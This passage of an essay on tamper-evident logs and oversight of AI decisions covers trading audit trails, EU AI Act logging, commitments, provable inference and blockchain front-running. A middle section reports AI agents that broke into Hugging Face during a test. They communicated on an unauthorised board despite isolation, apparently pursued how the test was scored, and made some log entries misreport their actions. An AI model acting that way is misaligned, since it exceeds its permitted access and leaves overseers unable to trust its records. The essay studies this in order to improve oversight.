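The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 by three votes to two and specifically rejected access to source code without a subpoena. That December it adopted three principles that put the duties on exchanges instead. According to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg advances supplemental electronic trading proposal*, exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, have risk controls against them, and tell the CFTC when a disruption happens. The principles don't give the CFTC any new way to see what a trading algorithm decided or why.

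I think this story helps critics of supervisory access less than it seems to. Trading firms already keep order records for regulators, and source code is far more sensitive because it shows how the fund's agent will choose its future trades, while an order record shows what the agent has already done. Much of the objection that the code could be stolen was about where the CFTC would read it, which the agency could have fixed by adding a paragraph.

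### One database for every US order

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators needed nearly five months to publish a full explanation, partly because they had to piece the orders together from many sources. In 2012, the SEC told the stock exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator to create a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020.

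The database tracks each order for US-listed shares and options from the broker who first receives it through every change, cancellation and trade. Brokers report by the next morning. Each customer has one code across all brokers, so regulators can follow a person who spreads trades over accounts at five brokers. In the EU, order records stay with firms and venues, so a regulator would have to know which brokers to ask.

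Full records can help supervisors catch people who would otherwise be hard to spot. In December 2022 the SEC charged a trader at a large asset manager with tipping off a friend about the firm's coming orders so the friend could trade ahead of them. The SEC put the profits at about $47 million and said the audit trail helped uncover the scheme. The friend's trades would have looked harmless to anyone who couldn't compare them with the asset manager's orders.

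It is also expensive. In 2016 the SEC expected the central system to cost between $37 million and $55 million a year to run, but by 2025 the annual budget was close to $250 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's arrangement for dividing the costs, because the SEC had let the exchanges pass all of their share on to brokers without properly justifying it and had relied on its old cost estimates.

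The original plan was to collect customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and social security numbers. Two investors and a think tank sued in April 2024, arguing that the government was violating the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment by searching the affairs of millions of people it didn't suspect of anything. Others worried about hackers, who had broken into the SEC's own system for company filings in 2016. The hackers' associates traded on unpublished earnings reports and made at least $4.1 million.

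In 2020 the SEC stopped requiring social security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth, and in February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for most individual customers. It kept the customer code, so a regulator who sees a suspicious pattern can still follow it across brokers and then ask one of them for the name.

This compromise seems better than either of the original positions. A thief who copies the database gets a huge number of trades but not the names of the people who made them, though someone who already knows a few of a person's trades might be able to find the rest. The compromise doesn't settle the constitutional argument, because the government still collects everyone's trades without suspecting them of anything. In 2025 the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, ordered a review of the whole system, including its scope and cost.

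The audit trail suggests that a database of AI decisions should keep identities separate from decisions wherever possible. This is easier for the fund than for Ana. A regulator can study trades without knowing who placed them, but Ana's income, debts and repayment history may identify her even without her name.

### The EU AI Act's logs

The EU AI Act applies the supervisory model to AI more generally. It treats credit scoring as high-risk, so it covers Ana's refusal. It doesn't cover the fund's sale in the same way because, as ESMA notes, AI-based trading isn't currently on the high-risk list, which the EU reviews every year.

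Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). Both must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, sets a different rule. Banks keep them with the other documents that financial law requires, sometimes for longer. A regulator can request the logs if it gives its reasons, and must keep them confidential.

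These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to postpone them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The AI Act's logging duties have therefore yet to take effect, while regulators have had years of experience with the trading rules.

The plan is also vaguer. RTS 6 lists each field of an order record, while Article 12 mostly describes what logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system after its release. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It doesn't require the entry about Ana to include her income, or the log to be tamper-evident.

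The public gets a separate database, which lists high-risk systems but not individual decisions. Ana could look up who provides a scoring system and what it is for. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. The public therefore sees the least about some of the systems with the most power over people, and has to trust the authorities that can see more.

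Ana would have a right to ask the bank what part the AI played in her refusal, but the bank might not know. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. A bank may rent its model from one company, which builds on a second company's model and runs it on a third company's servers. The bank's own log often records only the service's inputs and outputs, not the model version, the prompt, the thresholds or the documents the system looked up. If the provider has since replaced the model, it may be impossible to tell which version was used in Ana's case.

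The AI Act tells each company to keep the logs "under its control", but this doesn't solve the problem, since some important logs may be controlled by a supplier that the Act doesn't treat as the provider or deployer. The trading rules are stricter. ESMA says that an investment firm remains fully responsible when it uses someone else's algorithm, and that its contracts must give it access to data, test documents and records. Vendors posed the same problem for Regulation AT, but the EU deals with it before anything goes wrong, because a firm shouldn't use a supplier's algorithm if the supplier won't agree to share records.

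AI researchers have started to ask for similar things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. It also calls for independent third parties to have secure access when they evaluate advanced systems, which leans towards verification by authorised people rather than by everyone. It warns that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, users, cloud companies and open-source projects, so the records will be spread across them too.

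### What investigators learned inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and the conditions they worked under.

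They relied mainly on a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board that the agents had used, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. From these they established that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had communicated on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

They also changed the explanation for the break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored. An agent's reasoning doesn't prove what drove it, but the investigators could compare thousands of messages and actions with the reasoning around them. Nobody could have made this comparison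 from outside, and OpenAI was very unlikely to publish the raw transcripts, since it limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to protect its intellectual property.

This investigation is probably the best recent evidence for private access to AI records. It also shows how much less access invited investigators have than a regulator would. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

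They took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. This unusually candid admission is a good argument for having investigators who don't need a company's invitation.

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test the new collection, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board,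 but that they could see only a little over 90% of it because parts of transcripts were missing. Regulators could test a bank's log the same way, by taking a sample of refusal letters and looking for the matching entries.

The records were incomplete, and in about 7% of the transcripts agents had also made some entries misreport what they had done. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI also didn't copy the message board until 20 July, a week after the period under investigation, and by then agents had enough control over the system behind it that they could have edited it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed much. If OpenAI had anchored the board's contents every hour, the investigators could have checked the copy against the anchors.

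The investigators also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word), so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had been. Any regulator with full access to a large company's AI decisions will face the same difficulty, probably with less money and help.

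Hugging Face was in a worse position. Brian Kuan, who develops logging software for AI agents, told Help Net Security, in *Halo-record*, that Hugging Face's own account describes roughly 17,600 actions over five days and says it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Kuan has software to sell, but the imbalance is clear, since the company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face had most of the record and could decide who saw it.

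## The case for publishing commitments instead of contents

Supporters of commitments would keep both Ana's file and the fund's trades off the public log. The bank would publish a short value that commits it to her record without revealing it, and would open the record only to Ana, a court or a regulator. The fund could open its records to everyone after three months. Neither could secretly change a record before opening it.

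This position owes a lot to *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), an article by computer scientists and lawyers, which argues that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. If the bank published its code, Ana still couldn't tell whether it had used that code on her. The article wants operators to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they applied the same rule to everyone and fixed the rule before they knew who the applicants were.

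Under their scheme, the bank would publish a commitment to its scoring rule before taking applications, perhaps in a newspaper. If Ana sued, a court could make the bank reveal the rule. The bank couldn't swap a rule that penalised her neighbourhood for a harmless one written after she complained. But a bank could meet this standard while refusing everyone in Ana's neighbourhood under a fixed rule, and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent rule can still be a bad one.

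They also noticed that an operator whose software makes random choices can cheat by rerunning it until it produces the result the operator wants. Their remedy is to derive all the random choices from one starting number, the seed. The seed combines a secret number the operator committed to earlier with numbers the operator doesn't control, such as one the applicant supplies. The problem matters more now than in 2017 because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The fund could ask its agent the same question twenty times and log only the answer it wanted.

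### Why a plain hash isn't enough

A hash fixes data but doesn't necessarily hide it, though people often assume that it does because the hash looks random. Suppose the log contains the hash of Ana's nine-digit identity number. There are only a billion such numbers, so a computer that makes a billion guesses a second can find the match within one second. If the log instead contains a hash of her whole entry, someone who knows everything in it except her income might have 100,000 amounts to try, which would take the same computer a ten-thousandth of a second.

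The usual solution is a salt, a long random value that the bank adds before hashing. The commitment to an entry e with salt r is

c = SHA-256(r ‖ e)

A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values. Even someone who guessed Ana's entry exactly would have to find the salt to confirm the guess, and trying every value at a billion a second would take around 10<sup>22</sup> years.

Each entry needs its own salt. If the bank used one salt for the whole log, Ana would learn it when the bank opened her entry, and could then test guesses about other customers' entries. She would have a hash to test them against, because the inclusion proof for entry 3 contains h4, the hash of someone else's entry.

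With salts in place, the bank and Ana would go through these steps:

1. **Commit.** On the day of the refusal, the bank picks a random salt, computes c, puts it in that day's Merkle tree and anchors the root. The public sees only the root.
2. **Reveal.** When Ana disputes the refusal, the bank gives her the entry, the salt and the inclusion proof.
3. **Check.** Ana hashes the salt and the entry together, then uses the proof to check that the result leads to the anchored root.

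The bank can't find a different entry and salt that give the same c unless it can break SHA-256. But it can lose the salt, refuse to open the commitment, or commit to nonsense. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight authority could then assume the worst about the missing record, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. This works only if the assumption is worse for the bank than the truth. If the record showed that the bank had mistreated thousands of people in the same way, the bank might prefer to lose Ana's case.

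### The Agent Flight Recorder

The Agent Flight Recorder, which Bindschaedler and colleagues published in September 2026, applies these ideas to AI agents. The operator encrypts the contents of each event and stores them privately. A separate short record holds the hash of the contents, the name of the tool, the time and a link to the previous record.

The contents have eight fields, and the model's reasoning is deliberately not one of them. For the fund's sale they might look like this.

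| Field | What it would hold |
|---|---|
| Intent | The order that the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the order, and their verdicts |
| Human approval | Who approved the daily limit, when, and what they saw |
| Execution | The exact order that the software sent |
| Effects | 38,500 shares sold |
| Context provenance | The prices and news that the agent used, with hashes |
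| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the sale, if any |

Recording intent and execution in separate fields helps investigators trace errors. If the model proposed selling 4,000 shares and the software sent an order for 40,000, an investigator can see that the error occurred after the model made its proposal.

The recorder groups events into epochs, for example of 100 events each. It builds a Merkle tree over each epoch's records and combines the tree's root with the result from the previous epoch:

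R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ‖ R<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here H is the hash function, M<sub>t</sub> is the Merkle root for epoch t, and R<sub>t</sub> is the epoch root, which the operator anchors on a blockchain. If the operator later deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch root no longer matches the remaining records.

To disclose events selectively, the operator derives a key for each epoch from one master secret, and a key for each event from the epoch key. Nobody can work out the epoch key from an event key, so an auditor who receives the keys to three events can read only those three. But someone with the epoch key can read every event in the epoch. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their design protects undisclosed events only when the auditor cooperates, and that this protection fails if a court orders the operator to hand over an epoch key.

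In tests on simulated workloads of 10,000 events, the recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes per event. These figures appear to be totals, although the paper describes them as overhead. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and used 272 bytes, so the recorder adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Both the total and the added time are tiny compared with the time a language model takes to answer.

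In tests where the researchers planted the attacks themselves, the full recorder also caught every deletion and reordering, as well as the edits and forks described earlier, with no false alarms. Their only real agent data was 38 events from five coding tasks. The results show that the design works as the mathematics predicts, but not how well it would work in a company where staff are careless and keys get lost.

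Anchoring 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself, assuming 100 events per epoch and particular transaction fees. Reducing the epoch to ten events would raise the cost on the cheap network to about $23, but at one event per second, an intruder could rewrite only about the last ten seconds of the log. Many operators won't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that parties who already agree on an auditor may find a transparency log or a timestamping service cheaper.

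The stated limits are more serious than the costs. The log may be incomplete, because an action that bypasses the recorder never enters it. The blockchain also doesn't keep the contents available, so if the operator loses the only copy of its encrypted files, nobody can read the log, although anyone can still prove that it existed.

The design also seems to have the same weakness as plain hashes, because its short records contain a hash of the unencrypted contents and the paper doesn't mention a salt. An auditor with a record but no key is supposed to learn nothing about the contents, but could test guesses about predictable details, such as how many shares the fund sold. Adding a random salt to each event would fix this.

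### Proving that the committed model gave the answer

Commitments to the bank's rule, Ana's data and the refusal don't show that applying the rule to her data gives a refusal. The bank could commit to a fair rule and then refuse Ana for some other reason. A court could check by opening all three commitments and rerunning the calculation. Kroll and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the bank prove that the committed rule and data give the committed decision, without opening any of the commitments. The bank could also prove facts about the rule, such as that Ana's score would have been the same if she were a man.

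Roughly, the bank turns the calculation into a huge set of equations and encodes them as polynomials, so that one wrong step produces a different polynomial. The verifier then checks the polynomials at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points, so a false claim will almost certainly fail if the verifier chooses from far more than d points. The bank also mixes in random values so that its answers reveal nothing else about Ana or the rule.

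A credit-scoring model is usually small, so this should take the bank fairly little computation. Large language models are much harder. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a language model and then prove that a response came from that model. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented another system the same month and compared the two.

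| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion parameters |
| Text per run | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Proving time on one GPU | 223 seconds | 92.5 seconds |
| Size of each proof | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| What it checks by default | The most likely next token after each prompt | Every generated token, and where the reply stops |
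| Hides the model's weights | Yes | No |

Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the models are closer in cost than they look.

Proving still takes far longer than running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. For 4,096 tokens, Sable takes 50 times as long to produce a proof as Solberg's own software takes to run the model, and about 90 times as long as faster standard software. The proof costs 6.4 cents at public prices for the hardware, which the bank could afford for a loan. Proving the 7.5 million model calls that Barton and colleagues counted in their trading experiment would cost about $480,000 if the calls were of similar length.

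Proving time has fallen quickly. Per parameter and token, Sable needs 40 to 64 times less of it than zkLLM, a system from 2024. However, Solberg used a faster GPU, and zkLLM hides the model's weights, which Sable does not do. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public, or auditors who are allowed to see them.

Another problem is that both systems prove a modified version of the model. Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding depends on the order of operations, so the same question can give slightly different results depending on how the server groups its work. A proof needs exact results, so both systems replace the model with one that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version picks a different most likely token from the original at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's does so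 at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the test text. If a company served the original model and proved the modified one, the proof could be about an answer that the customer never received. To avoid this, the company would have to serve the modified model.

By default, FlashProve checks a single token, which is enough if the model's answer is "refuse" or "approve" but verifies little of a long letter. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but with a looser test.

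Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid the modified model by checking random samples of the original computation and allowing for rounding. If half the computation is bad, k random checks all miss it with probability 2<sup>−k</sup>. Song assumes that a cheat may make 2<sup>64</sup> attempts and wants their total chance of success below 2<sup>−40</sup>. This takes about 104 checks, and the design makes 105 of each of three kinds. However, by default, a provider can skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Proofs also aren't fast yet, since one for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time under a weaker security setting.

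Providers that don't need to keep all their model's weights secret have a much faster option. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and later opens one path through the network, which reveals some of the weights. A full zkLLM proof for Llama-2-7B took 388 seconds in the same comparison.

### Trusted hardware and logs of software

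Trusted hardware is another way to show which model ran. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces to the chip's manufacturer. The signed statement, called an attestation, lets an outsider check which program produced an answer and requires far less extra computation than a zero-knowledge proof.

In exchange, the outsider has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, as Song points out, and the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from its physical behaviour. This is a bigger problem for accountability than for ordinary security, because the operator under suspicion often owns the machine. In 2025 researchers built TEE.fail, a device costing less than $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract signing keys from Intel servers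 that passed all the official checks. A bank probably wouldn't do this to win a dispute with Ana, but a government or an AI company with billions at stake might.

Hardware could also help with missing entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway between an agent and its tools in a trusted environment, so that outsiders could check that the operator hadn't disabled the recorder. They haven't built this.

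Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, combines attestation with a public log to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple adds a hash of each version of its server software to an append-only log and publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers that attest to running a logged version can read it, much as browsers reject certificates that aren't in public logs.

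Apple's log shows which software runs but not what it decides. The servers delete each request after answering it, so no record of the decision remains. That suits people who ask their phones about a rash, but Ana needs the bank to keep her record. The bank could use both kinds of log. A public list of software hashes would show when it changed its scoring software without exposing any customer, and Ana's private record would identify the version used to refuse her.

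### Tang's three steps

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, made a similar proposal for AI safety testing in August 2026. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) starts from the risk reports that AI companies publish about their models. Outsiders can't confirm that the model they are using is the one in the report, or that the test transcripts are complete. A company could also change a model without changing its name.

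As a first step, Tang proposes that companies publish a hash of every deployed version as part of the model's name, and run the model so that others can replay its answers exactly. The hash is easy to publish, but most current servers can't support exact replay because of the rounding problem. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab showed in 2025 that a server can avoid this problem by fixing the order of operations, although this makes the model slower.

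The next step is to run the safety tests inside trusted hardware, which would produce an unalterable record with complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs. The company then couldn't delete an embarrassing answer, but it could still run the whole test ten times and publish the best run. Kroll and colleagues worried about this kind of cheating with random choices. To prevent it, the company would have to announce each test in advance, or the hardware would have to record every run.

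Finally, the company would place a copy of the model in escrow and commit to a release schedule, for example releasing it once public models exceed it on every risk the company tracks. After the release, anyone could compare the model with the published hash and check the old test results. Tang suggests that, until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

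This is delayed disclosure for a whole model, and it seems sensible for models that will be harmless in a few years. But a condition like Tang's is harder to apply than a fixed date. Someone has to judge whether public models have caught up, and the company may have reasons to say they haven't. The escrow holder would also be an attractive target for theft. Giancarlo had the same worry about a regulator holding trading firms' source code.

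### What still leaks, and who may open a record

Tang hopes to make testing open, private and secure without trading one off against another. Commitments greatly reduce the conflict between accountability and secrecy, but they do not remove it.

Even without any contents, a log reveals how busy its operator is. The Agent Flight Recorder closes an epoch after a fixed number of events, so the public anchors come faster when the agent does more. If the fund's agent usually anchors once an hour and suddenly does so five times in ten minutes, rivals may guess that it is trading heavily. Encrypted mempools, which hide blockchain trades until the network has fixed their order, can leak timing similarly. Ana's inclusion proof also reveals the tree's approximate size, since a proof with 10 hashes means roughly 500 to 1,000 entries.

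The operator can hide most of this by anchoring at fixed times and adding dummy entries until every tree is the same size. The design in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) makes every entry equally long, which hides the size of each event but not the number of events. For zero-knowledge systems, Song similarly requires that the size of a proof, its arrival time and any failure to produce one don't depend on secrets.

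Someone also has to decide who may open a record. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues describe a "recursive oversight problem", in which whoever oversees sensitive information learns more and could misuse it. They suggest technical tools that require several parties to agree. For example, the bank, the regulator and a consumer group could each hold a share of the key to Ana's record, and any two could open it. This would prevent the bank from keeping the record closed on its own and the regulator from browsing everyone's files alone. The law would still have to specify who gets a share and what Ana can do if the key holders refuse her request.

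Opening a record is also irreversible, because the reader can copy it. A leak from a committed log may be worse than an ordinary leak. If the thief also takes the salt and the inclusion proof, anyone can check the file against the public root, and Ana can't plausibly claim it is fake.

The biggest loss from publishing only commitments is that outsiders can't search the records themselves. Andrew Ayer found Symantec's improper certificates by reading the logs, and he would have found nothing if they had contained only salted commitments. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, which deals with secret court orders for surveillance, offers a partial solution. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to their actions, prove in zero knowledge that they had behaved consistently, and jointly calculate public statistics without showing each other their data. A bank could use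 the same methods to publish reliable refusal rates for each neighbourhood. This would help Ana, but only if someone had thought to ask for those figures, whereas a student reading a public log might find a pattern that nobody had thought to ask about.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* shows how a government could prove that secret records comply with rules that are also secret. There may be a case for this in intelligence work, but it seems a bad tradeoff for loans, because Ana would learn that the bank had followed a rule but not what the rule was.

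Commitments and proofs also don't ensure that an entry is true. If the bank had misread Ana's income as 2,100 euros, it could still give her a valid zero-knowledge proof that its rule refuses people who earn that little. The bank could reduce such errors by accepting income figures that her employer or the tax office has digitally signed. It could also send Ana her entry with the refusal letter, since she is most likely to notice the mistake.

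## How visible blockchain transactions are exploited

Hiding the fund's trades behind commitments is worthwhile only if rivals would exploit trades they could see. Blockchains provide evidence on this because traders there have been able to see each other's transactions for years, and many run bots that profit from this information.

Suppose the fund's agent wants to buy ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, on a blockchain-based exchange. Its software signs a transaction and sends it to the network, where it waits in the mempool until someone includes it in a block. If the mempool is public, anyone can read the order before it executes. Whoever assembles the next block chooses which waiting transactions to include and in what order.

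### Who orders the transactions

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) described how bots were exploiting visible transactions on Ethereum. At the time, miners assembled the blocks and usually put the transactions with the highest fees first, so bots that spotted the same opportunity kept raising their fees to get ahead of each other. In November 2018, someone offered ten times the market price for an obscure token, probably because of a typing error. A bot bought the token and sold it to them in a single transaction. Daian and colleagues estimated that bots had earned at least $6 million from risk-free trades like this.

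Daian and colleagues used the term miner extractable value (MEV) for the profit that miners could take by choosing, ordering or inserting transactions. Ethereum replaced its miners in 2022, and the M now stands for "maximal". Daian and colleagues also warned that MEV could give miners a reason to rewrite old blocks if those blocks contained enough profit. Anchoring a log on a blockchain assumes that nobody can profitably rewrite old blocks.

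Today Ethereum randomly picks a validator to propose each block, about every 12 seconds. Most validators choose among blocks assembled by specialist builders, taking the one whose builder offers them the highest payment. Mizrach and Yoshida (2025), in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*, found that two builders make nearly 80% of the blocks.

A builder doesn't have to follow the order in which transactions arrived. Stock exchanges nearly always fill orders at the same price on a first-come, first-served basis, and brokers who jump the queue can be penalized. Mizrach and Yoshida note that the New York Stock Exchange's market-making firms paid more than $240 million in fines in 2004 for trading ahead of their customers.

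### Intentions and history

A transaction in the mempool shows what someone is about to do, and once it is in a block it is a record of what they did. Most MEV depends on seeing the transaction while it is still pending, because a bot can't get ahead of a purchase that has already happened.

A log of AI decisions mostly records past actions. By the time the public reads that the fund's agent sold 38,500 shares this morning, nobody can sell ahead of that trade. The large sums that bots make on blockchains are therefore a weaker argument against public logs than they seem.

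The distinction no longer holds when an action takes time. Suppose the log records at nine o'clock that the agent has decided to sell 40,000 shares, which it then sells gradually until the market closes. Most of the selling is still to come when the decision is logged. An operator who immediately published the proposed orders in its Agent Flight Recorder would be running something close to a public mempool.

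### A sandwich attack, step by step

The best-known way to exploit a visible pending trade is a sandwich attack, in which a bot buys just before the victim's trade and sells just after it. *Hybrid Encrypted Mempools* cites a dashboard that shows at least one sandwich attack in about a third of Ethereum blocks.

The attack works because people on many blockchain exchanges trade with a pool of two currencies rather than with individual sellers, and a formula sets the price. The simplest formula keeps the product of the pool's two balances constant.

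Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, a token worth about a dollar, and charges no fees. The product of the two amounts is 2 billion, and one ETH costs about 2,000 USDC. If the fund's agent spends 20,000 USDC, the pool has 2,020,000 USDC. To keep the product the same, it must hold 2,000,000,000 / 2,020,000 = 990.10 ETH, so the agent gets 9.90 ETH.

Now suppose a bot sees the order in the mempool and spends 40,000 USDC first.

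| Step | USDC in the pool | ETH in the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000,000 | 1,000.00 | |
| The bot buys | 2,040,000 | 980.39 | The bot gets 19.61 ETH |
| The fund buys | 2,060,000 | 970.87 | The fund gets 9.52 ETH |
| The bot sells | 2,019,220 | 990.48 | The bot gets 40,780 USDC |

The bot gains about 780 USDC, and the fund gets almost 4% less ETH than it would have got alone. Lin, Li and Lai (2026), in *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?*, give a general formula for the profit when the pool starts with X USDC, the victim spends q and the attacker spends a:

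profit = aq(2X + a + q) / ((X + a)² + aq)

The profit keeps growing as the attacker spends more. With enough money, a bot could take almost all of the fund's 20,000 USDC.

Traders guard against this with a slippage limit, which cancels the trade if they would get much less than they expected. With a 1% limit, the fund's purchase goes through only if it gets at least 9.80 ETH. The attack described above would leave it with 9.52 ETH, so the purchase would fail and the bot couldn't profit from it. But a bot that spends about 10,126 USDC leaves the fund with just enough ETH for the trade to go through, and still gains about 202 USDC. The limit caps the fund's loss at roughly 1% of the trade but doesn't prevent the attack. A tighter limit would reduce the maximum loss, but more trades would fail when the price moved for ordinary reasons.

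Lin and colleagues show that, if the direction of the trade and the slippage limit are public, the bot's operator needs to know only the smallest amount the fund might spend. A given purchase by the bot worsens the price proportionally more for a small trade than for a large one, so the smallest trade is the most likely to exceed its slippage limit and fail. If an attack in this pool costs 20 USDC, knowing that the fund will spend more than about 2,000 USDC is enough to guarantee a profit. Publishing a rough size band for a pending order could therefore be nearly as harmful as publishing the order.

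People can also profit from a trade after it has happened. If the fund buys alone, ETH costs about 2,040 USDC in the pool afterwards, but may still cost 2,000 elsewhere. Anyone who notices can buy ETH elsewhere and sell it to the pool, gaining up to 198 USDC. This doesn't hurt the fund, which already has its 9.90 ETH, and it brings the pool's price back into line with the market.

### Attacks on supposedly protected transactions

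Many traders now avoid public mempools, so Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues searched six blockchains for sandwich attacks on transactions that had some protection from front-running (*No Place to Hide*, 2026). The search covered July 2023 to June 2026.

They looked for an address that bought and then sold in the same pool, with someone else's purchase in between. On most of the blockchains, the amounts bought and sold had to match within 1%, and the two trades could be at most five blocks apart. The rules for Solana differed to suit its design. No transaction could count as both a victim and part of an attack.

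A busy trading bot that buys and sells all day can produce this pattern by chance, and such accidents have distorted other MEV statistics. To exclude them, Heimbach and colleagues kept only bots with at least 100 sandwiches, of which at least 60% made money. Sandwiches also had to make up at least a quarter of the bot's trades.

| Blockchain | Protection | Attacks | Bots | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
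| Solana | Only validators about to produce blocks receive transactions | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | Public mempool, but first come, first served | 38,567 | 12 | $643,000 |
| Ethereum | Users send transactions privately to builders | 30,607 | 7 | $255,000 |
| Base | One operator privately receives and orders everything | 1,889 | 4 | $2,400 |
| Arbitrum | Similar to Base | 0 | 0 | None |
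| Monad | Similar to Solana | 0 | 0 | None |

The net profit exceeds $346 million, and all but about $900,000 of it is from Solana. The zeros offer limited reassurance because Monad launched only in November 2025, and Solana had been running for more than three years before the first attack that Heimbach and colleagues found there.

Keeping transactions private seems to have worked fairly well on Ethereum. Using the same method for both, Heimbach and colleagues found 1.79 million attacks on public transactions, about 58 times as many as on private ones, even though the public share of trades fell from 60% to under 20% over the three years. The count of attacks on private transactions is probably too low, because it leaves out bots that mainly attack public ones. But these attacks were also harder to carry out. About 92% of them made money, compared with 99% of attacks on public transactions,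 and the attacker's trades usually landed far from the victim's, sometimes in another block.

Many of the private Ethereum transactions had passed through order-flow auctions. These services show details of a user's transaction to other traders, who bid for the right to trade just after it, and the user gets part of the payment. The rules forbid trading ahead of the user. Heimbach and colleagues checked the records of four such services and found 63% of the victims in at least one of them.

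Bots may have been able to uncover information hidden by two of the services, MEV-Share and MEVBlocker, by comparing what they published. MEV-Share publishes selected details of a transaction with a double hash, which is a hash of the transaction's usual hash. MEVBlocker publishes the usual hashes but hides sensitive details and mixes in fake transactions. A bot can hash MEVBlocker's entries again and look for matches in MEV-Share. A match shows that the transaction is real and lets the bot combine the details from both services. About 28% of the victims traced to an auction appeared in both, though this doesn't prove that bots used this method. A decision log that shows different parts to different readers could have the same weakness, because versions that may be safe separately can reveal more when someone compares them.

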